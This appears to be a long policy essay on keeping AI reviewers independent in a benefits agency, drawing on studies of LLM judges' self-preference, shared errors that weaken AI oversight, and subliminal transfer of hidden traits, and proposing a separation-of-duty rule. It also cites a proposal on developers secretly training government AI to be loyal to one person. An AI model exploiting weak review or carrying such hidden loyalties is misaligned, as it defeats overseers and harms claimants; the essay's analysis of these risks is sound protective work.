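Language models, like officials, can be poor reviewers of their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models corrected errors in their own output as well as they corrected errors from outside. The shortfall, which it calls a blind spot, was 64.5 per cent on average and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The models corrected more of their own errors when they were made to continue with a word such as "But" or "However", so they had some ability to correct these errors that they were not using.

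Reviewing work in a new session, where the earlier output arrives as outside input, made little difference in Song's experiment. On a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, fresh sessions got 28.6 per cent and reviews within the original session got 27.1 per cent, and the gap was not statistically significant.

Hiding who wrote the work does not help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Each ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it. Even Qwen did, although its answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements. Removing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8 per cent, so the judges seem to have been responding to something in the answers themselves.

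Models from the same family may favour each other too. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts. No judge evaluated its own answers.

The researchers compared the support each family's answers got from their own family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges. Comparing how one judge treats its own family and the others would be misleading, because a strong family deserves more wins. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The most likely explanation is familiarity, since judges could predict their own family's text more easily. Allowing for this reduced the effect by 61 per cent.

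Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4 per cent of comparisons in this experiment, which is a more serious fault in a reviewer than a family bias of a few points. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference for the three models whose answers it tested, including one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. It is therefore better to test a particular pair of systems for family bias than to assume it.

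Family may be the wrong category anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similarly two models answer questions, whoever made them. Their measure is

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if they have nothing in common, so raw agreement would overstate their similarity. A score of zero means that they agree no more than independent models would.

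They then had nine judges mark answers by 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for each model's actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

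This can happen without any preference. A judge model will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself, and similar models give the same wrong answers more often. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which agrees with the leaderboard results. If the trend continues, an agency that upgrades both of its systems may have fewer errors overall, but its reviewer may catch a smaller share of them.

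### Traits that pass from one model to another

The agency might train its appeals system on thousands of the first system's decisions, since these examples are easy to get. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that training one model on another's outputs can pass on traits that do not appear in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, explain the design and repeat part of it. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal and then writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter the sequences and use them to train a "student", a copy of the same base model. They train another copy on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. If the first student names the animal more often than the second, the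 preference has passed through the numbers.

The repetition worked, but the results varied by model and target. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of replies, against 0.06 per cent for the comparison student. For a few animals, Qwen students became less likely to name the target. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

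Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small added set. They found that the trait no longer passed to the student when they retrained all the weights, and that it mostly vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

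Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found the effect in a small model, Pythia-160M, after retraining all its weights, so the effect does not require LoRA. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and how much its probability of naming the animal typically rose in those cases.

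| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

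Traits therefore transfer much more strongly between models with a common origin, but they can transfer without one. More data can partly make up for the difference between model families. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher was instructed to identify itself as GPT. Although all such names were removed from its output, a Gemma student trained on 100,000 examples ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

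These experiments dealt with favourite animals, politicians and names. They did not test whether a student becomes worse at catching its teacher's mistakes, which the agency would need to know. They are still a reason to ask what data a developer trained a reviewer on, as well as which base model the reviewer came from.

Models can also resemble each other without any known link. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected short answers from 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 28 of 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of the replies. Choosing the same word is harmless, but it suggests that models from different developers have similar defaults when a question has no right answer. Many discretionary decisions involve questions of this kind.

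### Shared errors and shared control

Knowing whether two AI systems err independently isn't enough to determine whether one party can direct both. Similarly, two people can hold separate offices but not make decisions independently.

| | One party can direct both systems | No party can direct both |
|---|---|---|
| **Many errors in common** | One operator runs two sessions of the same model | An agency and a tribunal each run their own copy of one published model |
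| **Few errors in common** | One operator runs two dissimilar models | An agency and a tribunal run dissimilar models, with no common developer or owner |

Suppose the agency buys the two most dissimilar models it can find. Its director, under pressure to cut spending, tells the first to refuse any claim with a missing document and the second to uphold those refusals. Both follow their instructions, so a claimant whose landlord will not supply a receipt is refused at both stages, even though the models' errors have a low correlation. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, observe that developers often describe the parts of an AI system as separate agents even when one central workflow directs them all. Whoever designed that workflow still controls the part called the reviewer.

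Now suppose an independent tribunal hears the appeals, and the agency has no influence over its budget, staff or instructions. If the agency and the tribunal use the same model, both may misread the same kind of foreign birth certificate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Someone who found wording that made the agency's system approve a false claim could try it again if the tribunal reviewed the case.

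If the developer hosts that model, the tribunal also has a control problem, because the developer can change both systems at once. The tribunal could prevent this by running its own copy of published weights, but the two systems would still share errors. Using a different company's model might reduce the shared errors, but it would not solve the control problem if both companies had the same owner.

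The two questions also need different evidence. An investigator can find out who can direct a system by checking who may edit its instructions, replace the model, cut off payment or withhold its findings. Contracts and access records will show most of this. Finding out whether two systems share errors requires running both on cases with known answers and counting how often both fail. The cases should come from the agency's own work, because results vary with the task. The three frontier models that were right 92 per cent of the time on one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets averaged 71 per cent on another. The test also has to be repeated whenever a developer updates either model.

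## A possible incompatibility rule for AI systems, worked through

Computer security has long had a rule, called separation of duty, that resembles a ban on holding two offices. It bars any one user from holding certain combinations of roles, so an employee who orders goods cannot also approve the payment for them. A government could adapt the rule to the AI systems it uses, but it would have to decide who or what counts as the user.

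### Separation of duty in computer systems

Many organisations control access to their computers by role, a method known as role-based access control. Anyone with a role has its permissions, such as permission to approve payments. Ferraiolo (2001) set out a general model of this method. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the model became an American National Standard in February 2004.

The model's static rule consists of a set of roles and a number *n*, which is at least 2. No user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. If the set contains "billing clerk" and "accounts receivable clerk" and *n* is 2, nobody may hold both roles. An organisation with four purchasing roles could set *n* at 3, so that a user could hold any two of them but no more.

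Each user can therefore hold at most *n* − 1 of the roles. Filling all *k* roles in the set takes at least

*k* / (*n* − 1) holders, rounded up.

The four purchasing roles need four holders if *n* is 2, but only two if *n* is 3. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, reverses this calculation to find how many roles a set must contain before the rule requires a given number of people. If *n* is 3, for example, the set must contain at least five roles to require a third person.

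The dynamic rule lets a user hold all the roles but not use *n* or more of them in the same logged-in session. In Ferraiolo's example, a cashier who is also a supervisor must temporarily give up the cashier role, which closes the cash drawer, before she can approve corrections to it. In *Mistretta*, Justice Blackmun applied a similar test to judges who also hold another government position.

Li and colleagues argue that the dynamic rule does not separate duties. A user can log in under one role, do half of a sensitive task, log out, and log back in under the other role to finish it. The rule limits how much power she has at any moment, which is useful if someone steals her session, but it does not require a second person to take part in the task.

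A stricter method records who performed each step on each order. As with recusal, a person who has performed one step on an order may not perform another step on the same order, but may do so on a different one. This also closes a gap in the static rule, which Li and colleagues illustrate with an employee called Bob. Bob places an order, loses the ordering role, and then receives the payment role. He can now approve payment for his own order, and the static rule allows this because he never has both roles at once.

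According to Ferraiolo, separation of duty is meant to make fraud and major errors impossible without collusion. Organisations make collusion less likely by dividing the tasks among people with different skills or divergent interests. This reasoning does not apply easily to AI, because two copies of a model can make the same mistake without colluding. The standard model also defines a user as a human being, and mentions "intelligent autonomous agents" only as a possible extension.

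### A benefits agency with three AI roles

Suppose the benefits agency, which has one AI system for claims and another for appeals, adds a third to draft eligibility rules that officials then adopt. Both the agency and the incompatibility rule worked out here are invented, and no law or technical standard contains such a rule.

When *n* is 2, each holder may have only one of the three roles, so the agency needs three holders. How hard this requirement is to meet depends on the definition of a holder.

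| Holder | What would comply | Does the rule bind? | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Three sessions of one model | No, the agency meets it trivially | 1 |
| Model family | Three models with no common origin | Yes, it limits the choice of models | 3, or 1 if a developer's separately trained base models count as different families |
| Operator | Three bodies that each deploy and instruct one system | Yes, it limits who may run the systems | 1 |
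| Developer | Models from three companies | Yes, it limits the choice of suppliers | 3 |

The operator version changes how government is organised more than what it buys. All three systems could use the same model, as long as a ministry ran the one for drafting, the agency ran the one that decides claims, and a tribunal ran the one that reviews appeals. Britain is closer to this arrangement than the United States, because it sends benefit appeals to a tribunal outside the department that decides claims, while the US Social Security Administration employs the judges who hear appeals against its own decisions.

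The developer version removes some of the shared errors but leaves the shared control, because the agency could keep all three systems under one director's orders as long as it bought them from different companies. A rule that covers both operators and developers would also remove the shared control, but the agency would then need three operators and three developers.

Setting *n* at 3 would reduce the number to two but would let one holder combine any two roles. The agency could then give deciding and reviewing to the same company, the combination most likely to harm a claimant.

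### Trigger, consequence and enforcement

A complete rule also has to specify when it applies, what follows from a breach and who enforces it. It might read:

1. No operator and no developer may hold more than one of these roles: drafting eligibility rules, deciding claims and reviewing appeals.
2. Companies under common control count as one holder. A model counts as the work of every developer whose weights it started from.
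3. Anyone who can change a system's instructions, model or settings, or order someone else to do so, holds that system's role.
4. The rule applies when a public body deploys a system, when a supplier updates one, and when suppliers merge or change owners.
5. A holder with two roles must give up one within 60 days. The government chooses which, and human staff hear appeals in the meantime.
6. A holder that takes over the reviewing role may not hear appeals against its own earlier decisions.
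7. A claimant who lost an appeal while the reviewer also held another role may have the appeal heard again.

The sixth clause deals with Bob's problem. Without it, a company could decide claims until June, take over appeals in July, and then review its own refusals.

Deployment is the easiest trigger to apply, because the government knows when it is about to start using a system. Checking before signing the contract would be better still, since a supplier that has already won both roles will press for an exception. Updates are harder, because a company could replace its own model with one built on a rival's, and nobody outside the company might notice. Contracts would have to require the company to notify the government of any change of base model.

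The fifth clause gives the holder time to comply because a merger can create a breach without any action by the agency or the staff who run the systems. Similarly, when a French deputy becomes a minister, the ban on holding both positions takes effect only after a month. The government should choose which role the merged company gives up, because the company would probably keep the more profitable one, and losing the system that decides claims could delay payments.

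Reopening decisions is much more disruptive than removing a system from a role. Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims a month and hears 500 appeals, rejecting 400 of them. After a three-month breach, reopening every claim would mean 30,000 new decisions, many for people who had already won. Reopening only the rejected appeals would mean at most 1,200. Voiding every decision would also put in doubt payments that people had relied on. France's Conseil d'État avoided this kind of harm when it held that a minister's decree remained valid.

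If one company drafts the rules and decides claims but a separate company reviews appeals, the seventh clause does not apply. The claimant has had an independent review, so it is enough for the first company to lose one of its two roles.

No single body would enforce every part of this rule well. The procurement office sees the contracts before anyone deploys the systems, but it may be reluctant to reject a supplier that the agency wants. An auditor independent of the suppliers can inspect access records and test the systems later. A court can order a new appeal. Unlike the reservists' association in *Schlesinger*, a claimant who has lost her benefits has a personal stake, but she cannot complain about a shared supplier unless she knows about it, so each decision letter should name the operator and developer of the system that produced it.

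An official could check three roles for breaches by hand, but checking a whole government would be much harder. Li and colleagues prove that checking whether a group smaller than the required minimum has all the permissions for a task is, in general, coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. Even at that size, it is quick to check whether any one user holds two forbidden roles, and the group check is also manageable when a task needs only two or three people. This is a reason to prefer a short list of forbidden pairs to a general requirement that enough independent parties take part in every decision.

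### Three ways round the rule

Suppose the deciding system and the reviewing system come from companies with different names, but one investment fund controls both. The second clause treats the two companies as a single holder, but the government can enforce it only if it knows about the shared control. It would need to require bidders to disclose who ultimately controls them, and it would need to cancel contracts if the disclosure was false.

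Partial ownership is harder to judge. Court filings reported in March 2025 showed that Google, which develops its own models, owned 14 per cent of its rival Anthropic. The two companies would count as two holders under a test of control, but as one under a ban on any financial interest, like the one for auditors in Illinois. Such a ban could disqualify many pairs of large developers that have investors in common. Control is the better test because the rule is meant to stop one party from directing both systems. A large minority stake with a right to block decisions should probably count as control too.

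Counting companies would miss two unrelated suppliers that had built on the same published model, but the second clause covers them because it also depends on where the weights came from. It does not cover a company that trained a new model on another model's output, or two models that resemble each other for no known reason. Extending the clause to all training data could make nearly all developers count as related, since they train on much of the same public text.

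The agency should therefore handle shared errors separately, with a limit in the contract on how often both systems may fail on the same test cases. A supplier can disclose a shared base model before bidding, but nobody can determine in advance how much the two systems' errors will overlap, so shared errors do not suit a rule about who may hold a role.

The last and most ordinary way around the rule is for the agency to buy two unrelated systems from unrelated companies and have the same three people in its IT department write the instructions for both. Ferraiolo's model of role-based access control solves a similar problem: a senior role that inherits a junior role's permissions also inherits its restrictions. If a billing clerk may not be an accounts receivable clerk, she may not be the accounts receivable supervisor either. The third clause copies this by treating anyone who configures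 a system as holding that system's role.

Under this rule, nobody can be senior to two roles that exclude each other, because that person would hold both. An agency head who can give orders to the staff of both systems therefore breaks the rule, however carefully the agency has divided the staff below him. The agency can comply only by moving the appeals system outside his authority, for example to a tribunal. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts agency heads from its separation of prosecutors and judges, but an exemption here would leave the most powerful person free to direct both systems.

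The third clause cannot cover everyone with authority over a system, since a legislature can change the law that governs every system. It should cover only people who can give instructions about how a system works or makes decisions. A minister who proposes the tribunal's annual budget would not be covered, although he might still have some influence over the tribunal.

Li and colleagues point out that no ban on combining roles can work if one role already carries every permission for the task. An administrator's account that can change all three systems is such a role. Anyone using it has no need for a second role, so the government would have to abolish the account or split it.

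### Published proposals and procurement rules

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the best-known proposal for dividing control of government AI. People trying to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom have refused. If AI systems replaced them, a leader might need far fewer people. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that a developer could secretly train its systems to be loyal to one person. Among other safeguards, it recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

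This division spreads one function among several holders, which Jeremy Waldron would call dividing power, while the benefits agency's rule keeps different functions in different hands. But the limit on what one person may direct has the same form as the static rule with a higher *n*. If a military had ten AI systems and nobody could direct four or more of them, it would need at least four people in charge. Buying from several companies also limits how many systems one disloyal developer could control, though less so if the companies all started from the same base model.

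*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) divides the work inside a single computer system. One layer proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, and a third issues the authorisation, which a checkpoint verifies before anything happens. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it reports no experimental results. The design would make unauthorised actions harder, but it does not require different parties to hold these functions. All the layers could belong to one operator and use one developer's model.

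*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances on a much larger scale. It treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes that each should limit the others. Because the scheme sorts actors by kind, it does not by itself prevent one company's systems from holding several roles in the same agency.

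Existing procurement rules come closer to the benefits rule, although they were written for other problems. US regulations have long required contracting officers to look for organisational conflicts of interest. A company that writes the specification for a product normally may not supply it, and a company may not evaluate its own bid without safeguards. A contracting officer could reasonably apply the same thinking to a company whose appeals system would review decisions made by another of the company's systems. But the officer may accept measures that only reduce the conflict, and the head of the agency can waive the rules.

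In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to avoid depending too heavily on one AI vendor, for example by making sure they could move their data elsewhere. An agency could comply while using a single supplier in all three roles, as long as it could leave. Federal law also lets agencies maintain an alternative source of supply by excluding a company from a contract competition. The permitted reasons include lower costs and reliable supply, but not keeping two decisions independent.

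The most useful tool is in the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, which allows a public body to split a contract into lots and limit how many one bidder can win. If the benefits agency made each role a separate lot and set the limit at one, it would have the static rule with *n* at 2. The limit exists mainly to preserve competition and secure supply. It applies to bidders, so two resellers of the same developer's model could each win a lot. The agency would need further conditions on where the models came from.

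### Objections

One objection to an incompatibility rule for AI systems is that they do not hold office. Officials have the legal power to grant or refuse benefits, so on this view the duty to keep decisions independent should fall on them. A model cannot resign or answer to a court, and it has no career to protect. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply that AI systems can exercise power without being persons, since they already influence who gets a job or a loan. Boer and Sileno argue similarly that the design of an AI system distributes powers, duties and chances to contest a decision, whether or not its designers think of it as an institution.

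The benefits rule doesn't depend on the answer, because operators and developers are people or organisations, which can lose a contract and appear in court. The objection does count against making an instance or a model family the holder, because neither can owe a duty. It also shows a limit of buying different models. Madison relied on officials who wanted to defend their own branch, and a model from another company has no such motive, though the tribunal's staff might.

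The shortage of suppliers is a more practical difficulty. If five developers can do the work and each may take only one role, the agency can choose among five for the first contract, four for the second and three for the third. A merger would reduce the choice further. Companies might also avoid the less profitable roles to stay eligible for the best one.

The agency could ease this by allowing one company to both draft rules and decide claims while keeping the reviewer separate, so that two developers would be enough. Drafting and deciding are the easiest roles to combine, because officials have to adopt the drafts before they take effect and claimants can still appeal to an independent reviewer. However, the company could favour wording that its own system handles well, even if claimants find it confusing. That risk is probably acceptable if there are only a few competent suppliers.

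The rule may also bar the best model from a role. Suppose the best available model wrongly decides 80 claims in 1,000. If the same model then reviews every claim and misses 60 per cent of the errors, 48 remain. A weaker model from another company might miss only 40 per cent, because it makes different mistakes, leaving 32. But if it also overturns 2 per cent of the 920 correct decisions, it adds about 18 new errors, for a total of 50, slightly more than the 48 without the rule.

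These figures are invented, but the agency could measure the real ones on its own cases. If no other developer's model does at least as well, it would make sense to let the agency waive the ban on a shared developer for a fixed time and publish the test results. It should not be able to waive the ban on a shared operator. A tribunal can use the best model as easily as the agency can, so having someone else run the appeals system would not make it less accurate.

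The strongest alternative is to have people hear the appeals. At two hours each, 500 appeals a month would take 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff. Having people decide all 10,000 claims at the same rate would take about 140 staff. The agency could therefore use AI for claims and people for appeals at a modest cost, and it would no longer need a different developer for the reviewing role. A human reviewer counts as a separate holder under the rule, as long as the agency's director can't tell her what to decide.

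Human review works only if the reviewer reaches her own decision. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in countries including the United States, the Netherlands and China, most of them for surveillance or policing. They found that users could nullify human oversight by following procedures loosely. If the benefits reviewer reads a summary by the deciding system and almost always accepts its recommendation, the system in effect holds both roles. An auditor could test for this by giving reviewers some cases with deliberately wrong recommendations.

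Sania and colleagues also found that fragmented systems can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody answers for the result, which is a reason to be careful about dividing the work. A claimant whom the agency wrongly refuses might hear that the drafting company wrote an unclear rule, the deciding company applied it as written, and the reviewing company was only asked to look for obvious mistakes. Their six cases cannot show how often this happens, because they chose the systems partly for the documents available. But the risk is real enough that one public body should owe the claimant a correct decision, and compensation if she doesn't get it, whichever supplier was at fault.

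Disclosure would cost less than any of this. The agency could publish who supplies and instructs each system without changing the arrangements. Researchers could then compare agencies that use one supplier with agencies that use several, and check how many wrong refusals each corrects on appeal. Without that comparison, a government would have to decide whether to adopt the developer part of the rule largely from laboratory tests. Disclosure would not help a claimant who learned that one company's model had both refused her claim and rejected her appeal, because she could not take the appeal anywhere else.
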